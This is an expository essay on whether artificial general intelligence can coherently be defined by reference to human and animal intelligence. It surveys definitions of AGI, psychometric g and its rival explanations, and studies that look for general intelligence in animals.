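# Whether artificial general intelligence can coherently be modelled on human and animal intelligence

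## What does "general intelligence" mean, and how could the idea fail?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI systems that can handle a wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which is built for a single task. Definitions differ, but most use humans as the standard. *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019), for instance, describes AGI as AI that can solve almost all the tasks that humans can solve. Several large companies say AGI is their goal, and it also comes up in arguments about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

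People who look at the same systems disagree about whether AGI already exists. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March 2026 that it does, after an interviewer proposed the odd test of whether an AI could start a company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Four academics at the University of California San Diego also believe that AGI has arrived, as Johnson reported for the university. But researchers at Google DeepMind had just proposed comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, and current models did much worse than ordinary people on some of them. Some of this disagreement is about the machines, but some may come from the phrase "artificial general intelligence" itself.

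### Where the term came from

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term "AGI". Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist writing in the journal *Science*, says the founders of AI wanted machines with general intelligence comparable to that of humans. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted one of them, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine as intelligent as an average person within three to eight years. It would be able to grease a car, read Shakespeare, make jokes, play office politics and fight. Over the following decades, researchers built narrow programs instead. The best known was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell attributes the popularity of "AGI" to a reaction by computer scientists who disliked this narrowing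 of their field.

Two people independently came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but hardly anyone noticed. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that "Real AI" seemed too controversial. "Strong AI" implied that other AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later cofounded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the term caught on.

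Goertzel, who did most to spread the term "artificial general intelligence", liked its echo of the "g factor", the statistic about people that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also conceded that "general" was a problem and should not be taken literally, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives the plainest reason for modelling general intelligence on people, which is that human intelligence is the only instance anyone can study. In *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) describe a long-held view that AGI must emulate the human brain as the prototype. Legg takes a looser view, treating what people can typically do as a minimum standard. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* points out that modelling general intelligence on people assumes the human kind is the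 "real" kind.

Shevlin and colleagues would not accept that there is only one example of general intelligence. They point to communication and social learning in bees, long-range navigation in migratory birds, and memory and tool use in crows and their relatives. They count all of these as intelligence because the animals reach their goals in varying conditions. If general intelligence means the full scope of what people and their civilisations can learn to do, there is one example, but if it means flexibility, there are many, in different degrees.

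### Three things with one name

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others, so the correlations between tests were all positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a single statistical factor, g. In this sense, general intelligence is *a statistic about a population*. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) stress in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that g is a feature of the sample of people who took the tests and does not measure how general any one of them is.

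Shevlin and colleagues instead define general intelligence as the ability to use the same core suite of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks. This is a general capacity of one mind, so it would make sense to ask whether the last person on Earth had it. They contrast this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned by playing millions of games against itself but could not apply anything it had learned to another domain.

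The remaining sense comes from computer science. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in response, whether it is a person, a crow or a program. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They formalised this as universal intelligence, which scores an agent by its average success over all computable environments. *An ideal agent* would have general intelligence in this sense to the highest degree, and real agents have some fraction of it. Calderonio (2025) collected published definitions of AGI in *The Start Button Problem*, and their recurring element was the ability to achieve a variety of goals, which is close to Legg and Hutter's wording.

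Shevlin and colleagues' definition seems to fit Legg and Hutter's less well than they think. Legg and Hutter count only results. Ten thousand unconnected programs, each written for one environment, with a switch that picks the right one, could achieve goals in a wide range of environments without having any common resources.

Individuals can have a general capacity even if their population has no general factor. A hundred clones, for example, might all be able to cook, keep accounts, find the way home and pick up a new card game, and all get identical scores on tests of these things. Each clone would have a general capacity, but the population would have no general factor, because a general factor summarises differences between individuals and the clones' scores don't differ. Real tests show a milder version of this effect. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain that test-makers leave out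 very easy items, since everyone solves them, and very hard ones, since no one does. Anything all healthy people can do therefore adds nothing to g, however much general capacity it takes.

Suppose a hundred computers each run the same four separate programs, for chess, weather forecasting, translation and route planning, and differ only in processor speed. The faster ones do better at everything, so scores on the four tasks correlate positively and one factor accounts for nearly all the variation. This population has a strong general factor, but no computer in it has a general capacity, because none can use what is in its chess program to plan a route. The clones are the reverse case, since each has a general capacity but the population lacks a strong general factor, and neither group comes close to the ideal agent.

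### Two professions, two pictures of intelligence

Mitchell observes that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from people who study human and animal cognition. She writes that AI researchers often picture a single agent that optimises for a reward or a goal, as AlphaGo optimises for winning. On that picture, it is natural to think of intelligence as something a machine could have far more of, and she cites a prediction of machines thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people.

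According to her, most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a complicated mixture of general and specialised capabilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche, and would deny that it is a quantity on a single scale that somebody could increase. Many also doubt that the "cognitive" part can be cleanly separated from the body, the emotions and the society in which a person grows up.

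Within days, Xu (2024), a doctoral researcher on AGI who translated her article into Chinese, replied to her sketch of the two camps in *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"*. Xu agreed that it reflects how most people currently understand AGI but called many of its points open to question. Her claim that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence needs qualifying. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs and analyses mental tests, does have one, and that AI researchers have largely ignored it in their debate. Both statements can be right, because psychometricians have defined a statistic exactly, while there is still no agreed definition of the capacity.

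Researchers who study cognition have no settled alternative either. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, complain that comparative psychologists argue endlessly over which species have which capacities and whether those capacities are domain-general (usable on many kinds of problem). They blame vague concepts borrowed from everyday talk about people. An essay in Aeon goes further, arguing that intelligence is a rule of thumb humans use to spot traits they value in one another, and that a search for AGI misses the point. If that is correct, the concept of intelligence is a problem even before it is applied to machines.

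### Four ways the concept could fail

Critics who call AGI incoherent may be making any of several complaints, and a reply to one is often no reply to another.

The most serious failure would be *contradiction*, where nothing could meet all of the concept's requirements at once. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) finds this fault in the popular definition of AGI as a system that can solve any problem. "Any problem" includes the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that. One can narrow the class of problems until a machine could solve them all, but then the claim depends entirely on which class is chosen, and "universal" means only competence in a bounded domain. The argument is sound against the definition as stated, but it does little to undermine the view of Goertzel,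 who never expected total generality, or of anyone who asks only for breadth.

An argument *equivocates* when a word or phrase changes its meaning between one step and the next. For example, someone might argue that a century of testing has shown that people differ in general intelligence, that general intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and that testing has therefore shown how people differ in that ability, so a machine with a higher test score would have more of it. The first premise is about the statistic g and the second is about the ideal agent, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if each premise can be defended separately. The mistake is easy to make because Goertzel liked the term's echo of g and because the AI debate is far removed from psychometrics.

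A claim suffers from *missing reference* when it contains the word "general" and no indication of the tasks over which the system is supposed to be general. Majumdar's remedy is to make the tasks part of the definition. A *task distribution* is a set of tasks together with the weight that each one carries in the judgement. Writing μ for the distribution, A for the agent, B for its budget of computation, memory and time, and Π for its score on a task τ, he defines generality as an average:

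$$G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)]$$

Which system counts as more general depends on μ, the distribution that weights the tasks. Suppose a program scores 1.0 on desk work and 0 on household chores, while a person scores 0.6 on both. If desk work gets nine-tenths of the weight, the program averages 0.9 and beats the person, but if it gets three-tenths, the program averages 0.3 and loses. Without the weights, there is no fact about which is more general, and Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI made without specifying a distribution is undefined rather than false.

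The weight given to different tasks in definitions of general intelligence has changed, though the name has stayed the same. Minsky's 1970 list of tasks included greasing a car and having a fight. Mitchell recounts that proponents narrowed the definition to "cognitive" tasks after robots turned out to be harder to build than chess programs. OpenAI's definition covers most economically valuable work.

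How an evaluator groups the tasks also affects which agent looks more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues construct two agents that each answer 62.5% of the same 24 items correctly. The first looks more general because it gets some items right in all six tasks, while the second fails two tasks completely. But the second answers easy items reliably and fails only as they get harder, whereas the first gets every item in one subject area wrong, including the easy ones. Whoever proposes a definition can fix this by stating the tasks, their weights and how they are grouped. Majumdar doubts that "human-level" specifies these things, because people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of human tasks.

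The remaining way the idea could fail is *failed transfer*, where a measure that works for people does not work for machines. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its users say it measures, and it can have this for one population but not another. In the classic case, scholars predicted that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, but Deep Blue won without it.

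Shevlin and colleagues explain why intelligence tests designed for one kind of subject often don't suit another. Most people have much the same kinds of memory, senses and limbs, so they can be compared fairly on a common set of tasks. This is already harder across animal species. The mirror test of self-recognition is useless for a species with poor eyesight, and a tool-use task suited to an octopus's arms has to change for a fish, which must use its mouth. Artificial systems lack even the shared ancestry that animals have. Hoping to find a common basis for comparison, the same group launched the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that tested programs in a simulated physical world on tasks from animal research that they had not practised.

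Most AI evaluation relies on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that people treat scores on some benchmarks as a proxy for general intelligence and rarely examine what the tests measure. The concept of human intelligence is also open to question. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) revive a charge of circularity from 1923, when the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test.

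Vagueness is different from these four faults. A vague word has borderline cases. There is no exact day on which a kitten becomes a cat, for example, but people use both words without trouble. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues group intelligence with health and well-being as concepts that both describe and evaluate, and doctors manage well enough with "healthy". Goertzel uses a vague term well when he remarks that some systems are more general than others, though none is totally general. When a term's only problem is vagueness, people can reasonably draw the line in different places and still agree about the clear cases.

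Definitions of AGI do not always agree on whether a system qualifies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human ability tests or the efficiency of learning. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so another judge might score them differently. But changing a borderline score would not reconcile the definitions, which in Aguilera Briones's view measure different quantities.

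## What does general intelligence mean in people?

The main evidence that people have something worth calling general intelligence comes from more than a century of comparing their scores on mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. The pattern is well established. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology, although the paper rejects the usual explanation of it. Psychologists disagree about whether one ability lies behind all the scores or many separate abilities produce the pattern.

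### Spearman's table

The finding goes back to Spearman's *General Intelligence*, a paper of 1904. At one preparatory school he collected the pupils' rankings in four subjects, a ranking of their musical talent, and their results on a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He then worked out the correlation for every pair:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
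|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between Classics and hearing. The numbers shrink fairly steadily towards the right and the bottom, so whatever correlated best with one activity tended to correlate best with the others. Spearman took this order as a sign that all six activities depended, to different degrees, on one common factor. After correcting for measurement error, he put the ratio of the common factor to the factor specific to each activity at 99 to 1 for Classics and 49 to 51 for music. For judging weights, which he had tested at a village school,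 it was 19 to 81.

His samples were small (the pitch results come from 22 children), and his corrections were generous. But he interpreted the correlations cautiously. He attributed them to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later work. Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group of them.

### How a table becomes a factor

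The simplest way to extract a general factor is principal component analysis. The analyst first rescales the tests so that each has a variance of 1, variance being a measure of how widely scores are spread. Six tests then have a total variance of 6. Next, the analyst looks for the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. Its variance is the largest *eigenvalue* of the correlation table, written λ₁, and its share of the total is λ₁ divided by the number of tests, k. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share is easy to work out by hand:

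$$\frac{\lambda_1}{k}=\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Spearman's correlations average about 0.61, so the formula gives the first component roughly 68% of the variance, and an exact calculation from his table gives nearly the same. If the six activities had been unrelated, its share would have been only a sixth. The first component's correlations with the activities, which psychologists call *loadings*, include 0.94 for Classics and 0.72 for music. Psychologists more often use factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. This usually makes the general factor's share smaller.

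Larger and more varied sets of tests give lower figures than Spearman's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* puts the usual share of variation in test scores explained by g at 40% to 60%, while Kovacs and Conway cite estimates of 40% and 50%. About half of the variation is therefore unrelated to g.

Kovacs and Conway stress that g follows algebraically from the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among all the tests. Any table of such correlations yields a general factor with a positive loading on every test, whether the scores come from schoolchildren or AI models. Finding g therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlations, which are what need explaining.

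The size of a first factor is poor evidence that there is an ability behind it. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed studies in which groups of two to six people took a set of tests together. On average, the first factor of the groups' scores accounted for 43% of the variance, about as much as g does among individuals. But every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce this group factor failed, partly or completely, and its average correlation with the groups' performance on other tasks was only 0.26.

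### The three-level model

A single general factor cannot explain why some mental abilities cluster together. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, the ability to picture an object turned round. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed replacing the general factor with several independent "primary mental abilities", but these also correlated with one another.

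Most psychologists now use a hierarchy of abilities. The best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which some AI researchers have borrowed to define AGI. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as inductive reasoning. The middle level contains broad ones, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned), visual-spatial ability, speed, and retrieval from memory. The top level is g, which in this model summarises the correlations between broad abilities rather than between individual tests.

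Including a general factor, g, at the top level is partly a choice. Raymond Cattell and John Horn's original model had no general factor; it came from John Carroll's survey of earlier studies. As Kovacs and Conway point out, an analyst can usually leave g out, let the broad abilities correlate with one another, and still describe the data well. The broad abilities also aren't equally related to g. In the studies Kovacs and Conway review, g correlates with fluid reasoning at 0.93 or more, and in some the two are statistically identical.

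### One cause or many?

*Psychometric g* is the factor that an analyst extracts from test scores. *Psychological g* would be a real ability or property of the mind that causes the scores to correlate. Kovacs and Conway illustrate the difference with a man called John. If psychological g exists, John may have used his general intelligence to answer both a vocabulary question and a mental rotation question. But test data support only the weaker claim that someone who beats most people on one test will probably beat most people on the other. That could be true even if John used different abilities for each.

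**A single common cause** is the most direct explanation. Suppose each person has some amount of g, which raises their score on every test, and the other influences on each test are independent of g and of those on other tests. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so two tests that each load at 0.71 correlate at about 0.5. Spearman thought of g as "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, denied that it was a mental process and suggested that it reflected the speed of mental operations. A property like speed could affect every ability without being an ability itself.

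Some brain injuries impair spatial skills and spare verbal ones, while others do the reverse, which is hard to explain if people use a single ability for both. Test scores have also risen unevenly over the generations. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose only 2 or 3 points in half a century. A defender of g can reply that these gains occur in specific abilities below g. Kovacs and Conway accept that this is possible, but they find the evidence from brain damage harder to dismiss.

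**Sampling** gives the same correlations without a common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to imitate test scores. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), he argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general ability.

Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements, and that being strong in one says nothing about being strong in another. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50. Any two tests will have about 25 elements in common. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50 and the two tests share a variance of 25, so they correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the share of the first component is

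$$\frac{1+9\times0.5}{10}=0.55$$

This is 55% of the variance, well within the range that psychologists report for g. But the model contains no general ability. The chance that all ten tests use a particular element is 1 in 1,024, so usually none of the 100 elements is common to every test.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's sampling theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. *Measuring mental capacity* shows that Thomson's and Spearman's models cannot be distinguished statistically using test scores alone, though they imply very different things about the brain.

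Thomson's model still leaves room for g as a person's total strength across the elements. Some people happen to be strong in more of them, and this total predicts how well they do on nearly any test. *Measuring mental capacity* offers a way to estimate an individual's capacity on Thomson's assumptions. The total is real, but it is a sum of many elements, and no single test draws on all of them.

The simple version of sampling theory has trouble explaining other evidence. If a test's loading on g depended only on how many elements it used, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. And if the elements were scattered at random through the brain, an injury should weaken every skill a little, but injuries can damage one skill and spare another. Thomson kept reworking his argument into the 1950s. *A gaggle of g's*, a recent history of the dispute, describes it as more a "fusillade"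 directed at Spearman than a debate.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed **mutualism** in 2006. In this theory, children's abilities start out uncorrelated, but progress in one helps the others grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a textbook, and arithmetic may help with reading a timetable or a graph. By adulthood the abilities correlate, though no single ability caused them to.

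Abilities need to help each other only a little to become correlated, as a simplified case with two abilities shows. Suppose reading and arithmetic each have their own limit, the two limits vary independently and by equal amounts across people, and each ability's final level is its own limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. People with a high limit for reading will then tend to be better at arithmetic too, and the two abilities will correlate at 0.47.

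Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning carries over between distant subjects as strongly as mutualism requires. They also argue that if mutualism were right, adults' scores on very simple mental tasks would correlate, but the studies they cite did not find this. They find mutualism more plausible as an explanation of why similar skills cluster together, since practice in one verbal skill could easily help another.

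**Process overlap** is Kovacs and Conway's own theory. They propose that answering most test questions requires both processes specific to the content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and *executive* processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress tempting wrong answers. No test requires all of the executive processes, but tests with different content often require some of the same ones. Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe this as a modern sampling theory, and Kovacs and Conway agree that it has much in common with Thomson's.

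Unlike Thomson, they do not simply add the processes together. Strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but verbal strength cannot make up for an executive failure. In their model, a question makes demands in D domains, each involving C processes, and the probability that a person answers correctly is

$$P=\prod_{l=1}^{D}\frac{e^{S_l}}{1+e^{S_l}},\qquad S_l=\sum_{m=1}^{C}a_l(\theta_{lm}-b_l)$$

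Here θ is the person's level on a process, b is how difficult the question is in that domain, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones in that domain. Each fraction is the probability of meeting one domain's demands, and the fractions multiply because the person has to meet the demands of every domain. Someone with a 0.9 chance of managing the verbal part of a question and a 0.3 chance of managing the executive part has a 0.27 chance of getting it right. Someone with chances of 0.5 and 0.9 does better, at 0.45, despite weaker verbal skills.

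Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. This would explain why test scores correlate more strongly in groups with lower average ability, a pattern that Spearman noticed. People in such groups more often fail questions of every kind because of the same executive limits, so their specific strengths make less difference to their scores.

Experiments on *goal neglect* give the idea some support. The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues asked people to read aloud letters from one of two streams on a screen and to switch streams when cued. Some people ignored the cue, even though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 did this, and almost no one with a fluid IQ above 100 did.

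Kovacs and Conway used their model to simulate data without any single general ability, and the data still fitted a model with a general factor (g) at the top. They conclude that g results from the correlations between test scores rather than causing them. They compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and occupation but doesn't produce them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities.

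Linda Gottfredson, a defender of g, claims in the title of her reply that process overlap theory "amplifies" g theory rather than opposing it. She has a point, because process overlap theory rejects a single general ability but keeps general-purpose processes. One can therefore deny psychological g and still think each human mind has a general capacity in Shevlin and colleagues' sense.

### Why g needs people to differ

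These theories all describe differences between people, which is why the hundred identical clones had no general factor. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by the spread of scores on each test. The clones' scores have no spread, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and g is undefined. Kovacs and Conway make the same point about the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would have abilities but not g. Jensen agreed that one could discover a mental process by observing one person, but that discovering a factor requires observing several people.

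Real populations are never so uniform, but they are uniform in some respects, and this affects what we can learn from g. Kovacs and Conway describe a pattern puzzle that people can't solve properly unless they see that the triangles come in three colours. In a population with normal colour vision, differences in colour vision would explain almost none of the differences in scores. If people with impaired but varied colour vision took the same puzzle, those differences might explain a great deal. People would need the same processes to solve the puzzle in both populations, and only the differences between them would have changed.

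g is not a list of what a mind needs to solve problems. Nor is it a fixed amount of something, since the share of variance in test scores that it accounts for changes between populations and generations.

### The case for g

Defenders of g can fairly say that it is not just an artifact of one set of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites research in which g factors from independently designed test batteries correlated above 0.95. Tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also correlate positively, though their designers never required this. The correlations are therefore not simply a product of how psychologists choose questions for IQ tests.

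But Thomson's model would produce similar agreement without any general ability. If two batteries each had twenty of his randomly assembled tests, their total scores would correlate at about 0.95. Agreement between batteries is good evidence that psychologists can measure g reliably, but it does little to identify what causes g.

The best practical argument for g is that it predicts outcomes such as job performance, academic results and health. Rowe and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.65 between g and job performance across types of work. That is about 42% of the variance, which is large for a psychological measure. But the *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), which puts g at the top of a widely accepted hierarchy, adds that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts. An index can also predict well without being a cause, as socioeconomic status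 does.

Biological evidence should be more decisive, because a common cause ought to exist somewhere in the body. Researchers have linked g or IQ to brain size, processing speed and working memory, and some have looked for a comparable factor in mice. But white matter integrity, which Kovacs and Conway consider a promising candidate, explains only about 10% of the variance in g. Studies have also found that g factors from different test batteries can correlate with different features of the brain, even when the factors are statistically almost the same.

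Fluid reasoning has a more consistent location, in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. One study of patients with brain injuries found that damage to these regions predicted 6.5 times as large a loss of fluid IQ as the same amount of damage elsewhere. Damage to each region contributed separately to the loss, which fits several overlapping processes better than one. The biological evidence so far favours some general-purpose machinery in the brain, but not a single thing that corresponds to g.

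### Could g guide the design of a machine?

Early in the AGI movement, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel dismissed any connection between their work and g. In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) thought this was premature, because whether there is a connection depends on what a project is trying to copy. In their terms, a project *emulates* human intelligence if it reproduces intelligent behaviour by any means that work, and *simulates* it if it reproduces the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

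For emulation, Serpico and Frixione think psychometric g might be somewhat useful because IQ tests could help to evaluate what a machine can do. This assumes that tests designed to compare people also work on machines. Simulation would need psychological g, which they call neurocognitive g, to exist in the brain so that engineers could copy it. They doubt that it does, and warn against building a machine around one general-purpose mechanism, as Wang had suggested. They would rather researchers built many specialised systems whose interactions produce generally intelligent behaviour.

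They are right that the correlation between IQ scores is not a reason to build a "g module". But the lack of a single g in the brain is a weak reason to avoid general-purpose mechanisms, since Kovacs and Conway's executive processes serve many kinds of task without forming a single ability. An engineer also needs to know about the abilities people share, and g is only a measure of how people differ.

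## Do other animals have general intelligence?

Researchers looking for general intelligence outside humans usually study other animals. Most have looked for correlations between test scores, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. A few studies of this kind appeared in the 1930s and 1940s, mainly on rats, mice and chicks in mazes, and the work resumed in the late 1990s. The results are mixed, and biologists disagree about what a positive result would mean.

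### Why would general intelligence evolve?

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, ask why natural selection would favour general abilities at all. The alternative is a mind made of *modules*, mechanisms that each solve one kind of problem. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strict sense, a module is fast and automatic, and the rest of the mind cannot influence how it works. A bird that stores food, for example, may have an excellent memory for places without being any cleverer in other ways. Modular behaviour can look intelligent until something disturbs it. A digging wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for her larva has to start the whole sequence again.

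Modules need little brain tissue and reliably bring an immediate benefit. General abilities seem to need much more tissue, which uses a lot of energy and slows an animal's growth. They are also useful only if the animal learns the right things in time. A young ape that is good at learning still has to find out what to attend to, which of countless possible actions to try, and how to act quickly enough.

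Burkart and colleagues think that social learning solves much of this problem. An infant that follows its mother and handles whatever she handles does not have to discover everything for itself, so extra brain tissue is more likely to produce useful skills. As evidence, they point out that bird and primate species that innovate more also tend to learn more from one another. In a commentary published alongside their article, *Negative results are needed to show the specific value of a cultural explanation for g*, Arslan, von Borell and colleagues (2017) object that researchers need data from less social species before they can credit social learning with the difference.

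An animal can have both general abilities and modules, and it can be hard to tell which produced a skill. Burkart and colleagues distinguish *primary* modules, which evolved, from *secondary* ones, which an animal learns with effort and practises until they become automatic. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, but genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. A fast, effortless skill therefore does not prove that an animal has an inborn module. A better test is to raise animals with foster parents from another species or population. If they acquire the foster group's habits, those habits must be learned.

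### Within a species and between species

Biologists look for a general factor, g, that summarises how individuals of one species differ, as it does in people, and for a cross-species general factor, G, that summarises how species differ. To find G, they compare each species' typical performance and check whether species that do well on one task also do well on others.

Neither factor implies the other. Suppose three species average 40, 60 and 80 points on a maze test and the same on a memory test, but within each species the best maze-runners have no better memories than the rest. Then there is a perfect G but no g in any species. Now suppose instead that within each species the best maze-runners also have the best memories, but the species average 40, 60 and 80 on the maze test and 80, 60 and 40 on the memory test. Every species has a g, but there is no G, because the species that are better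 at mazes are worse at remembering.

Some primate data show G without g. Burkart and colleagues suspect that this is because studies within a species usually test too few animals to detect g. That is plausible, but evidence for G still cannot substitute for the missing evidence for g.

### Testing individuals

The best evidence for g in animals comes from laboratory mice. The usual tests include learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and finding a way through mazes. According to Burkart and colleagues, the first factor generally explains 30% to 40% of the variance in mice's scores, similar to its share in people. Mice that scored well also did better on harder problems outside these tests, such as working out the meaning of a new item by ruling out familiar ones. Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their scores, so the factor is not simply boldness.

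Other results are negative. In 2003 Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice on mazes, detours and working memory, and also measured their activity and stress. The first factor explained only 19.4% of the variance, which Burkart and colleagues count as no evidence for a general factor (g). In 2006 the same group found a general factor in other mice, but only after leaving the control measures out of the analysis.

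Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier for cereal instead of grabbing straight at it. In another, it found food behind the same screen five times, then watched an experimenter put the food behind a second screen and had to search there.

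All 11 tasks loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings were only 0.25 to 0.54, lower than is usual in people. When two monkeys scored differently on a task, the one with the higher general factor score had done better 64.5% of the time. Some of this accuracy was automatic, because the researchers had estimated the factor from the same task scores. But when they repeated a similar procedure with random scores, only about 2% of the simulations were more accurate. The monkeys' performance therefore probably reflected a real but weak common factor.

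Results from chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children the same 16 tasks, some physical (space, quantity and cause) and some social (communication and understanding others). The children did better on the social tasks, and the two groups did about equally well on the physical ones. When the team later analysed individual differences on 15 of the tasks, it found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no single general factor in either group.

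It would be odd to conclude from this that people lack g. Burkart and colleagues point out that scores on some of the tasks varied very little, which makes correlations hard to detect. The children's age may also matter. If mutualism is right and abilities become correlated as they develop, the correlations should be weaker in toddlers than in adults.

In 2014 Hopkins and colleagues did find g in 99 chimpanzees, using 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of the same set. The results were stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later, and they estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in g. The two teams' methods explain part of the disagreement. Herrmann's team assigned the tasks to domains before the analysis, while Hopkins's let the data determine the grouping. Analysts can also *rotate* factors, rearranging them so that each task belongs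 mainly to one. According to Burkart and colleagues, g was present in Hopkins's data without rotation but seemed to be missing after it.

Pigeons are a useful comparison because their brains are very different from those of mammals. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested 22 pigeons on four touchscreen tasks, though not every bird completed every task. The tasks were learning which pictures went together, remembering a colour for up to eight seconds, adjusting when the rewarded colour changed, and pecking a lit circle quickly. They expected all the correlations between scores to be positive, but the strongest one in the middle of training was negative (−0.49), between speed and one of the memory measures.

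When Flaim and Blaisdell left out the speed task, all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component, which explained 44% or 45% of the variance. They had reason to leave it out, since they could not separate a pigeon's decision time from its movement time. But the four remaining measures are thin evidence. Two come from the same memory task, and the picture task had a loading of only 0.25 or less. Even four completely unrelated measures have a one in eight chance of all loading in the same direction. Flaim and Blaisdell themselves say the sample was too small.

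Wild animals are harder to test, so samples are often smaller still. Burkart and colleagues cite a study of 16 New Zealand robins, in which the first component of scores on six tasks explained 34% of the variance. Six unrelated tasks could give much the same result, because chance correlations in a sample this small raise the first component's share from a sixth to about a third on average. The robins' 34% is therefore poor evidence of g by itself, even though it seems close to the human figure.

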